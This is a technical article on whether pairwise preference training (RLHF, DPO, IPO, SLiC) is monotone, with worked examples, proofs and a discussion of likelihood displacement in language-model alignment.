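# Non-monotone preference optimisation and the trustworthiness of RLHF-style alignment

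## How language models are trained on pairwise preferences

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to fit judgements about which of two responses is better. Before this stage, developers train the model to predict a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They use the comparisons to teach the model to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests, so in practice much of what people call alignment happens at this stage.

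Developers expect each judgement to make the model more likely to produce the preferred response. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues call this property monotonicity in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), and they are one of several groups that have found cases where it fails.

### Responses, probabilities and pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

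$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here π stands for the model, which the literature often calls a policy. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Longer responses have tiny probabilities, such as about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for 200 tokens at 0.8 each. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and 4 × 10⁻²⁰ into −44.6.

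The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Possibly none of those others appear in the training data.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y and a rejected response z. The judge who chooses between the responses can be a human, but is often a strong language model. The responses can come from the model being trained, in which case the data are on-policy, or from elsewhere. For example, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained the models in *SLiC-HF* on 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries written by other models.

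Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the great majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. These datasets therefore record which response won, but not whether it won narrowly.

### From comparisons to scores

To learn from pairs, a developer needs an assumption that connects comparisons to some underlying quantity. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a score s, and the chance that y beats z depends on the two scores like this:

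$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)} + e^{s(z)}} = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference s(y) − s(z) is called the margin. If y scores 2 and z scores 1, the margin is 1, and y should win about 73% of the time. This rises to about 95% for a margin of 3 and falls to 50% when the scores are equal.

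Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 11, but the margin is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. In general, adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential in the fraction by eᶜ, and the factor cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization* for rankings of any length, with a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

Scores therefore have no natural zero. Two excellent answers can produce exactly the same comparison data as two terrible ones, and a developer cannot tell which case they are in, however much of this data they collect. "The score of y went up" is also ambiguous until someone fixes the scale's zero point.

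Giving each response a single number also assumes that responses form one ranking from worst to best. Human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) attribute the use of a single number to the decision to maximise a reward, and they accept that the approach is imperfect where no such ranking exists.

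### RLHF in two stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two steps. The developer begins by fitting a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. Fitting means minimising, on average over the preference pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed verdict. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 3 higher, the loss is 0.05, and if it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

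The second stage trains the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally one called PPO, for proximal policy optimisation) changes the language model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the model in training for diverging from the reference model π_ref, which is the language model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the model in training generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse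 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This optimisation problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the model's own responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(y), \qquad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

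If w were a probability distribution, this average would be the KL divergence between π and w, which is smallest when the two are equal. The values of w do not sum to one, but dividing them by their sum Z(x) repairs that, and Z(x) does not depend on π, so the repair leaves the best π where it was. Hence

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

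The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose only three responses are possible, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0, and let β be 1. The solution gives them probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With β at 0.5, the reward has more influence and the probabilities become about 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. The first response becomes less likely in both cases, even though its reward is higher than the third's, because the second response gains so much probability. Even in the exact solution, how a response's probability changes depends on the rewards of all the others.

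Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a real language model, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the solution.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by reading the exact solution backwards. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

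$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function corresponds to an optimal model, and the model determines the reward up to the last term. That term is the same for every response to a given prompt. It is a constant added to every score, which makes no difference to a Bradley–Terry prediction. So when one substitutes this expression for the scores of y and z, the troublesome Z(x) cancels:

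$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is something a computer can evaluate. What remains is to replace the ideal model π* with the actual model π and to fit it as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over the preference pairs:

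$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right)$$

The language model also serves as the reward model, scoring a response by β log(π/π_ref). Training needs no sampling and no separate reward model, but it does need the probabilities that the frozen reference model gives to the responses y and z.

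The DPO loss depends on the two scores only through their difference, the margin. Suppose β = 0.1 and responses y and z both have log-probability −20 under the reference model. One training run ends with y at −18 and z at −23, and another ends with y at −25 and z at −30. In both runs the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, even though y has become about seven times more likely in the first run and about 150 times less likely in the second.

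Tang and colleagues prove that DPO and a wider family of losses agree with RLHF at the global minimum of the loss. They also find that, away from that minimum, the offline loss generally restrains the model differently from RLHF's KL penalty. The offline loss involves only the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently generates.

### IPO and SLiC

DPO has a weakness when raters' verdicts are one-sided. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a share α of raters prefers y to z, perfect optimisation would make the ratio π(y)/π(z) equal to the reference model's ratio times (α/(1−α)) to the power 1/β. If three quarters of the raters prefer y and β = 0.5, the ratio is nine times the reference model's. If all of them prefer y, the ratio goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. A dataset with one verdict per pair looks like the unanimous case, so a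 slightly larger margin always lowers the DPO loss a little.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a target instead. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) has the loss as the squared distance between the difference of log-ratios and 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a threshold and is flat after that. If m stands for the margin as DPO defines it, Tang and colleagues can put all three losses side by side:

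| Method | Loss on one pair | at m = 0 | at m = 1 | at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The IPO row matches the earlier description up to a constant factor when β = 2τ. At a margin of 3, a further increase lowers the DPO loss, leaves the SLiC loss unchanged, and raises the IPO loss, so IPO training pushes the margin back down.

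The SLiC row simplifies the original method. Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge to plain log-probabilities, without a reference model, and added a second term, −λ log π(y_ref), which raises the probability of a target text such as a human-written summary. This term does not depend on the margin, and the DPO and IPO losses have no equivalent.

### Where preference losses stand now

DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and spread quickly among developers of open models. It has since become less central. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF and post-training, covers the recipes of four model families released in the second half of 2025, all of which include a preference loss. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 applied DPO to reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a version of DPO that corrects for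 response length, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check on the answer supplies the reward. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related classification loss in one offline stage, on data that a reward model had scored.

The pairs have also changed. Lambert describes an approach, which Olmo 3 adopted, where the quality gap between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. A response from a 32-billion-parameter model can serve as the preferred one and a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected one, without anyone having to compare the two texts.

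Overall, he thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it is one practitioner's view. If he is right, a defect in DPO-style losses matters most directly for open models. It could still affect other models through the reward model, because the first stage of RLHF minimises the same logistic function of a margin.

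### What the training is supposed to do

The ordinary expectation about all these methods is that training on "y is better than z" makes y more likely and z less likely. Bareilles and colleagues describe it as the core intuition behind the field, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, start from the same idea. It has a respectable source. Rafailov and colleagues compute the direction in which a DPO step moves the model's parameters, and for a single pair it is

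$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{s}(z) - \hat{s}(y)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\big]$$

where ŝ is the score β log(π/π_ref) and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. The factor in front is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order, so training concentrates on mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues label the first term in the bracket "increase likelihood" of the preferred response and the second "decrease likelihood" of the rejected one.

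Elsewhere, the same paper makes the weaker claim that the update raises the margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The stronger claim, about the probability of y itself, does not follow from the formula, because a single step moves the parameters along the difference of the two directions and both probabilities depend on the same parameters.

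## What it means for preference learning to be monotone

A method of learning from preferences is monotone if a judgement in favour of a response never counts against that response. In voting theory, similarly, a rule is monotone if a candidate never does worse because a voter ranked them higher. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies this idea to trained models by requiring that, when some raters move a response y up their rankings and change nothing else, the resulting model does not become less likely to produce y.

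With pairwise training, "works against y" has several meanings. A judgement can change the margin of y over z, the score of y and the probability of y, and these can move in different directions. The judgement can be a new comparison or a stronger verdict on an old one. The change also depends on which two models one compares. Bareilles and colleagues separate these cases and name most of them.

### Margins, scores and probabilities

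Four of their properties differ in which quantity must not move in the wrong direction. Here s is the score, π is the probability, and w is any response other than y.

| Property | Favouring y over z must never |
|---|---|
| Pairwise monotonicity | lower s(y) − s(z) |
| Individual-score monotonicity | lower s(y) or raise s(z) |
| Individual-probability monotonicity | lower π(y) or raise π(z) |
| Fully pairwise monotonicity | lower s(y) − s(w) for any w |

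Pairwise monotonicity is the weakest, because each of the others implies it. If s(y) does not fall and s(z) does not rise, their difference cannot fall. Fully pairwise monotonicity includes the case where w is z. For probabilities, suppose the model uses the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. That sum cancels when one takes the ratio of two probabilities:

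$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(z)} = e^{\,s(y)-s(z)}$$

The margin therefore rises exactly when the ratio rises, and the ratio cannot fall if the probability of y rises or stays the same and the probability of z falls or stays the same. DPO's score, β log(π/π_ref), also depends on the reference model's probabilities, but these stay fixed during training, so the conclusion is the same.

The converse does not hold. In the second DPO run described earlier, the margin grew to 0.5 while y became about 150 times less likely. Bareilles and colleagues consider probabilities arguably the more meaningful quantity for a language model, which makes sense because users only see what the model generates.

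### One comparison among three responses

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to show the problem. Each response has an embedding of two numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the two weights. The responses are a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1).

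Both weights start at zero, so all three scores are zero and each response has a probability of one third. We then take one gradient step of size 1 on a single comparison that favours a over b, using the Bradley–Terry loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of a over b.

1. At m = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.5.
2. The margin changes with the weights in the direction a − b = (−1, 0).
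3. The step therefore adds 0.5 × (−1, 0) to the weights, which become (−0.5, 0).
4. The scores of a, b and c become −0.5, −1 and 0.
5. The exponentials of these scores are 0.61, 0.37 and 1, which add up to 1.97, so the probabilities become about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.51.

The margin of a over b rose from 0 to 0.5, as it should. But a's score and probability both fell, and the winner is c, which did not appear in any comparison.

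For example, if the first number counts exclamation marks and b has twice as many as a, the model can only put a above b by giving exclamation marks a negative weight. This lowers b's score most, but it also lowers a's, while c's score stays the same because c has no exclamation marks. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues use the example to show that the nonlinearity of neural networks is not the root cause.

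The probability of a falls whatever the step size. With a step of size η, it becomes 1/(1 + e^(η/2) + e^(−η/2)), which is below one third for every positive η, though closer to one third when η is smaller.

A score can also rise while the corresponding probability falls. Suppose a is still (1, 0), but b = (0, 0) and c = (3, 0). The same step now raises the weight on the first number to 0.5, and the scores become 0.5, 0 and 1.5. Individual-score monotonicity holds, because the score of a has risen and the score of b has not changed. Yet the probability of a falls to about 0.23, because c's first number is three times a's and so its score rises three times as much.

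The opposite disagreement occurs with a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (3, 0). The score of a falls to −0.5, but the scores of b and c fall further, so the probability of a rises to about 0.51.

| a, b, c | Scores after the step | Probabilities after the step | Pairwise | Individual-score | Individual-probability | Fully pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (2,0), (0,1) | −0.5, −1, 0 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.51 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
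| (1,0), (0,0), (3,0) | 0.5, 0, 1.5 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.63 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | holds | fails | holds | holds |

The top and bottom rows have the same a and b, with the same scores. Only c differs, and it determines whether a becomes less or more likely. The scores of the two responses in a preference pair are therefore not enough to predict how their probabilities will change.

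### From margins to probabilities

Fully pairwise monotonicity deals with this by covering every other response. Bareilles and colleagues show that it protects the probability of y, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of s(y):

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{w} e^{s(w)}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{w \neq y} e^{-(s(y)-s(w))}}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the margins of y over the other responses. If no margin falls, no exponential in the sum rises, so the denominator does not rise and π(y) does not fall. The same argument works for DPO's score, where each exponential is multiplied by a fixed positive factor π_ref(w)/π_ref(y) and the margin is divided by β.

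The converse fails. Suppose y, z and w start with equal scores, then y gains 1, z loses 3 and w gains 1.2. The probability of y rises from 0.33 to about 0.45 and that of z drops to about 0.01, as individual-probability monotonicity requires, but y's score has fallen relative to w's.

Individual-probability monotonicity also requires that z becomes no more likely. Bareilles and colleagues describe the proof of this half as similar, but their definition of fully pairwise monotonicity does not support it. If the scores again start equal, and y gains 1, z gains 0.5 and w loses 1.5, then the margins of y over z and over w both grow, so the definition is satisfied. But the probabilities become about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, so the rejected response z has become more likely. The proof needs the mirror condition that z gains on no other response.

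An earlier definition, from Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia's *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, requires both that extra wins of a over b never lower a relative to any alternative and that they never raise b relative to any alternative. With both conditions, the algebra above applies to z with the signs reversed, and individual-probability monotonicity follows in full.

Even this strong property does not guarantee that the final ranking is right. Noothigattu and his co-authors give an example in which a beats b in three comparisons out of five, a beats c in three out of five, and b beats c in ten out of eleven. A majority prefers a to each of the others, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c, so b comes first. Monotonicity is part of the reason, because each additional win over c raises b's score relative to both a and c, and enough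 of these wins put b ahead of a.

### The zero point of a score

Unlike the other three properties, individual-score monotonicity depends on the choice of zero for the scores, which is arbitrary. Moving the zero can turn a rise in s(y) into a fall, even though it changes neither margins nor softmax probabilities.

As *Poolwise* (2026) points out, fitting absolute ratings would fix the constant, because the loss then penalises scores that are too high or too low overall. With comparisons, someone has to choose a convention. The example with c = (0, 1) shows how much depends on the choice:

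| Zero point | What the score of a measures | Change in the score of a |
|---|---|---|
| The linear model's own output | weighted sum of its embedding | −0.5 |
| b scores zero | margin over b | +0.5 |
| c scores zero | margin over c | −0.5 |
| All scores sum to zero | average margin over all responses, itself included | 0 |
| a and b sum to zero | half the margin over b | +0.25 |
| DPO's formula, with β = 1 and the starting model as reference | log of its new probability divided by its old one | −0.08 |

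All six rows describe the same step and the same model.

Most of these conventions are in use. Noothigattu and colleagues pick one alternative as a reference and set its score to zero. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty on the squares of the scores and proves that the fitted scores then sum to zero. This happens because shifting all scores by the same amount does not change the comparison terms, so the best fit uses the shift that minimises the sum of squares.

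The constant caused a practical problem for *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combines several reward models by, for example, taking the lowest of their scores. The lowest score is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. The paper therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero.

The convention also changes how strong individual-score monotonicity is. If the scores of y and z always sum to zero, each score is plus or minus half the margin, so individual-score monotonicity is the same as pairwise monotonicity. If all scores sum to zero, the score of y is its average margin, so fully pairwise monotonicity guarantees that the score does not fall. With DPO's formula, the score rises exactly when the probability rises, so individual-score monotonicity is the same as individual-probability monotonicity.

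Bareilles and colleagues include an extra term, β log Z, in their expression for the DPO score. This determines the scores only up to an additive constant, because adding c to every score also adds c to β log Z, and the equation still holds. A fall in the DPO reward of the preferred response always means that the response became less likely only if the reward is defined without this term.

### Adding a comparison or strengthening one

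The definitions so far use the phrase "favouring y over z". A dataset can come to favour y in two ways. It can gain a comparison that y wins, or an existing comparison can be strengthened in y's favour, which Bareilles and colleagues call intensification. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favour y, a rater's score might rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

Monotonicity covers an added comparison only if it carries the strongest possible verdict, which Bareilles and colleagues call unequivocal. If y already leads z by a wide margin and a new rater reports that y is only slightly better, the fitted margin should shrink. On a scale with no maximum, such as the real numbers, no verdict is unequivocal, so monotonicity covers only intensification.

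Ordinary preference datasets, by contrast, record only which response won. A verdict in them cannot be made slightly stronger, so small changes to the data have to be made by adding comparisons.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, who introduced the generalised Bradley–Terry (GBT) family for graded verdicts, defined monotonicity for intensification. They hold the set of compared pairs fixed and require that a's score never falls when its results against others improve. The definition is stated only for the winner, but it also covers the loser. If moving a verdict from 0.4 to 0.3 favours z, the move can never lower z's score, so the reverse move can never raise it.

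The same reversal closes the gap in the proof about probabilities. If a method is fully pairwise monotone for every dataset and every intensification, in both directions, the mirror condition for z follows. It is missing only when we know just that a single update was fully pairwise monotone. The argument does not apply directly to added comparisons, because deleting a win for y is not the same as adding a win for z.

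A definition must also specify how large a change in the data it covers. Local monotonicity concerns how the nearest minimum of the loss moves when the new comparison is added with a tiny weight ε. Bareilles and colleagues limit their main results to this case because a neural network's loss can have many minima. After a larger change, training might end in a different minimum, and the outcome would be poor evidence of the comparison's effect. They start from a minimum around which the loss curves upwards in every direction, so the nearby minimum is well defined.

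They argue that this is close to practice, since each comparison is one of very many. That is reasonable for a single comparison, which would carry less than 0.002% of the total weight in a dataset the size of the one used for *SLiC-HF* (64,000 comparisons). But a local guarantee does not cover a developer adding thousands of similar comparisons at once.

Global monotonicity covers changes of any size to any starting dataset. It is demanding when the loss has several equally good minima, because it must hold between every minimum before the change and every minimum after it. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues also use a global definition, which allows any sequence of changes as long as each favours the same alternative over some other alternative.

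### Two baselines

Whether the probability of y went down depends on the baseline. Two baselines are common, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

The before/after baseline compares a model with itself at an earlier time. Bareilles and colleagues use it to define gradient-descent monotonicity. They take a small step on the loss of one comparison and check whether the quantity moved the wrong way. Their single-step versions of the individual properties cover only y, not z. Most experiments also use this baseline, usually over a whole training run.

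Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's preferred responses during training that also lowers the loss. For a single pair, it is a fall in the log-probability of that pair's preferred response.

The with/without baseline compares two finished models, one trained on a dataset and the other on the same dataset with one comparison added or one verdict strengthened. It isolates the effect of that change because the rest of the data is the same. The definitions at the minimum of the loss use this baseline, as do those of Noothigattu and colleagues and those in both papers by Fageot and his co-authors.

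The two baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose a, b and c have separate scores that start at zero, c beats a three times, and a beats b once. We fit the scores by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus half the sum of the squared scores.

| Model | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Trained without "a beats b" | −0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
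| Trained on all four comparisons | −0.30 | −0.46 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Training on all four comparisons lowered the probability of a from 0.33 to 0.21. This is likelihood displacement, by Razin and colleagues' definition, for the pair in which a beat b. But the comparison with b raised a's final probability, which would have been 0.15 without it. The fall was caused by a's three losses to c. The result is consistent with theory, since this model belongs to the GBT family, for which monotonicity has been proved.

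In a language model, the other comparisons can even involve different prompts, because all prompts share the model's parameters. Conversely, a comparison may lower the probability of y while the rest of the data raises it by more. The probability then rises over the whole run, and a before/after measurement would miss the decrease.

The baselines agree when there is only one comparison and the starting model is what training would produce without it. The linear example with c = (0, 1) is such a case. With half the sum of the squared weights added to the loss, training to the minimum gives scores of about −0.40, −0.80 and 0, and the comparison itself causes the probability of a to fall to about 0.32. Experiments on a single preference pair, which Razin and colleagues ran alongside their larger ones, also help identify the cause of a fall because no other comparison in the preference data can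 explain it.

Bareilles and colleagues use both baselines. They plot the scores of preferred and rejected responses before and after each gradient step, while most of their theorems concern minima with and without a comparison. They believe studying minima gives perhaps more fundamental insight, but they list as a limitation that their theory does not capture the score changes in their plots.

The with/without comparison is the more useful baseline for a rater deciding whether to answer honestly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe monotonicity as a participation incentive, since an answer can only move the result in the direction the rater wanted. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues point out that without that assurance, people might withdraw truthful answers or give tactical ones.

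To check whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, a developer needs the before/after comparison and also needs to know which responses gained the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, such as a refusal in slightly different words, and catastrophic if it moves to substantially worse responses, such as one with the opposite meaning.

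## What has been proved about common preference losses

Of the four properties, only pairwise monotonicity has a proof that covers neural networks in general. Bareilles and colleagues show that adding a comparison in which y beats z raises the margin of y over z if the comparison has a small weight and the model is at a well-behaved minimum of the loss. They offer only sufficient conditions for the scores and probabilities of individual responses, and they doubt that language models meet those conditions.

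Their results apply to losses of the form

$$L(\theta) = R(\theta) + \sum_i \ell\big(m_i(\theta), c_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, mᵢ for the margin in comparison i, cᵢ for the verdict and R for an optional penalty on the parameters. DPO, IPO, SLiC and the GBT family all have this form, with different scores and different functions ℓ. Losses that also depend on the score or probability of a single response do not, and several proposed repairs to DPO are of that kind.

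### Why an added comparison raises the margin

Theorem 1 has four premises:

- The scores are smooth functions of the parameters, and so are the loss and the penalty.
- The loss on the new comparison falls as its margin grows, however large the margin already is.
- At the starting parameters θ*, the gradient of L is zero and its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite. This means that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
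- Some small change in the parameters would change the margin of y over z.

The proof shows how the minimum moves when the new comparison is added with a small weight ε. The margin of y over z is m, and its gradient is g.

1. Before the addition, ∇L(θ*) = 0.
2. After it, the new minimum must satisfy ∇L(θ) + ε ℓ′(m) g = 0.
3. Because H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation has a single smooth path of solutions starting from θ*.
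4. Differentiating along the path at ε = 0 shows that the parameters move by εαH⁻¹g to first order, where α = −ℓ′(m) is positive by the second premise.
5. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the margin gives

$$m(\theta_\varepsilon) - m(\theta^*) = \varepsilon\,\alpha\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g + o(\varepsilon)$$

The last term shrinks faster than ε. The inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite, so gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any nonzero g, and the margin rises when ε is small enough. The theorem gives no bound on how small ε must be.

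For DPO, α equals σ(−m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so Bareilles and colleagues can state the result for DPO as a corollary. (The printed corollary has the minimum of the verdict scale where the maximum belongs, evidently a misprint.)

A small case shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose three of four raters prefer y to z, and the margin is the only parameter. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or 1.10. At that margin, α is 0.25 and H is 0.75, so the formula predicts that a fourth vote for y will add 0.33 to the margin. The actual increase is 0.29, which moves the minimum to log 4, or 1.39.

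### Stronger verdicts and larger changes

Theorem 2, on intensification, requires a continuous scale of verdicts and a loss that falls more steeply as the margin grows when the verdict is stronger. Every GBT loss on such a scale qualifies, because it has the form Φ(m) − cm for some function Φ, where m is the margin and c is the verdict. Raising c by ε subtracts εm from the loss and changes the margin by εgᵀH⁻¹g. The theorem does not cover ordinary preference data with only two possible verdicts.

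Theorem 3 covers changes of any size by assuming that the loss on each comparison is convex in the parameters and that the penalty is strongly convex, so the total loss has exactly one minimum. The proof introduces the change gradually, applies the local result at every point and adds up the increases. Linear scores with a quadratic penalty satisfy these assumptions, but neural networks generally do not.

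Convexity is unnecessary if we assume global minima. The argument is short, though Bareilles and colleagues do not give it. Let model A have the lowest possible loss on the old data, and let model B have the lowest possible loss on an enlarged dataset that adds extra wins for y over z. B's loss is at least as high as A's on the old data but no higher on the enlarged data, so B's loss on the extra comparisons is no higher than A's. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that B's margin for y over z is at least as large as A's.

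This holds for any network and any number of added comparisons, but it is hard to apply because nobody can verify that a language model has reached a global minimum. The pairwise guarantee is broad but weak because the argument uses only the fact that the added term depends on the margin. It therefore implies nothing about the score or probability of y alone.

Theorem 1 does not apply to SLiC, because it requires a smooth loss and SLiC's loss has a kink at the threshold. The comparison of A and B still works. Below the threshold, an extra vote for y cannot lower the margin. Above the threshold, the extra vote adds nothing to A's loss, so A remains the best model if it was the only best model before.

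### The exception for IPO

IPO violates the second premise, and this changes the result. When the target margin is 1, its loss on a comparison is (m − 1)², which has a slope of +4 at a margin of 3. α is therefore −4 at that margin, and the same formula implies that another vote for y lowers the margin.

Other comparisons in a dataset can push the margin between two responses above the target. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024), which introduced IPO, uses a dataset in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. Suppose each response has its own score, the reference model is uniform, and τ = 0.5, so the target margin is 1. With only the first two comparisons, IPO can fit both exactly, with a ahead of b by 1 and b ahead of c by 1, so a leads c by 2. When the third comparison is added, the best compromise reduces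 both steps to 2/3, and a's lead over c drops to 4/3. The probability of a falls from about 0.67 to 0.56, although a won the added comparison.

IPO's target margin stops the learned margin from growing without bound when all the labels for a pair agree, but the target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for weakening the training signal on pairs whose true margin is larger than the target.

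IPO's behaviour makes more sense if a vote is read as a measurement of how much better one answer is than the other. For verdicts c of +1 or −1, the IPO loss (1 − cm)² equals m² − 2cm + 1, which is twice the GBT loss for normally distributed verdicts, plus a constant. Verdicts in that GBT model have no maximum, so +1 is a moderate verdict and should reduce an inferred lead of 2. But a rater who clicks on the better of two answers doesn't report how much better it is.

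IPO satisfies individual-probability monotonicity in full when raters change existing votes, provided that every response has its own score and a fixed distribution supplies both responses of each pair independently. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution under these conditions, in which the log of a response's new probability divided by its reference probability equals its average win rate divided by τ, plus a constant. If more raters come to prefer y to z, the win rate of y rises, that of z falls, and no other win rate changes. The probability of y therefore rises relative to every other response, and that of z falls relative to every other response. Adding a vote can break monotonicity because it also makes the pair count for more in the data.

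### The condition for individual scores

Theorem 4 concerns the scores of y and z separately, again for intensification. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the scores of all possible responses to the prompt, and define

$$K = S^{\top} H^{-1} S$$

The entry K(y, w) measures how much the score of w moves when the training data push slightly on the score of y. Favouring y over z pushes y up and z down, so to first order

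$$\Delta s(y) = \varepsilon\alpha\,\big[K(y,y) - K(y,z)\big], \qquad \Delta s(z) = \varepsilon\alpha\,\big[K(y,z) - K(z,z)\big]$$

Bareilles and colleagues require K to be max-diagonally dominant, meaning that no entry in a row exceeds the diagonal entry. Their definition allows ties, but the proof needs a strict inequality because, with a tie, the first-order change is zero and the sign of the overall change depends on higher-order terms.

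The difference between the two changes is the positive quadratic form of Theorem 1, so, to first order, the scores of y and z cannot both move the wrong way. When individual-score monotonicity fails, both scores fall or both rise.

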